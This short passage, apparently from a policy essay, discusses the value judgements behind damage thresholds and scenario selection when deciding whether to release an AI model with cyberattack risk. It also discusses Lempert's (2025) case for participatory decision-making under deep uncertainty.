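The invented threshold depends on similar judgements. A regulator who leaves a scenario off the list treats it as too unlikely to matter, and one who sets a limit of $5 billion is judging how much damage is worth accepting for the model's benefits. Choosing the 36 futures also involved such a judgement, since including $250 billion of damage was enough to put withholding ahead.

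Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that experts, decision-makers and the public should work through the options together, using several models. People affected by cyberattacks could then add futures that the company had overlooked or object to the limit on damage. This would make the judgements easier to challenge, but the company would still know more than the other participants about what its AI model can do. Participants would need access to the test results, some of which could help attackers.
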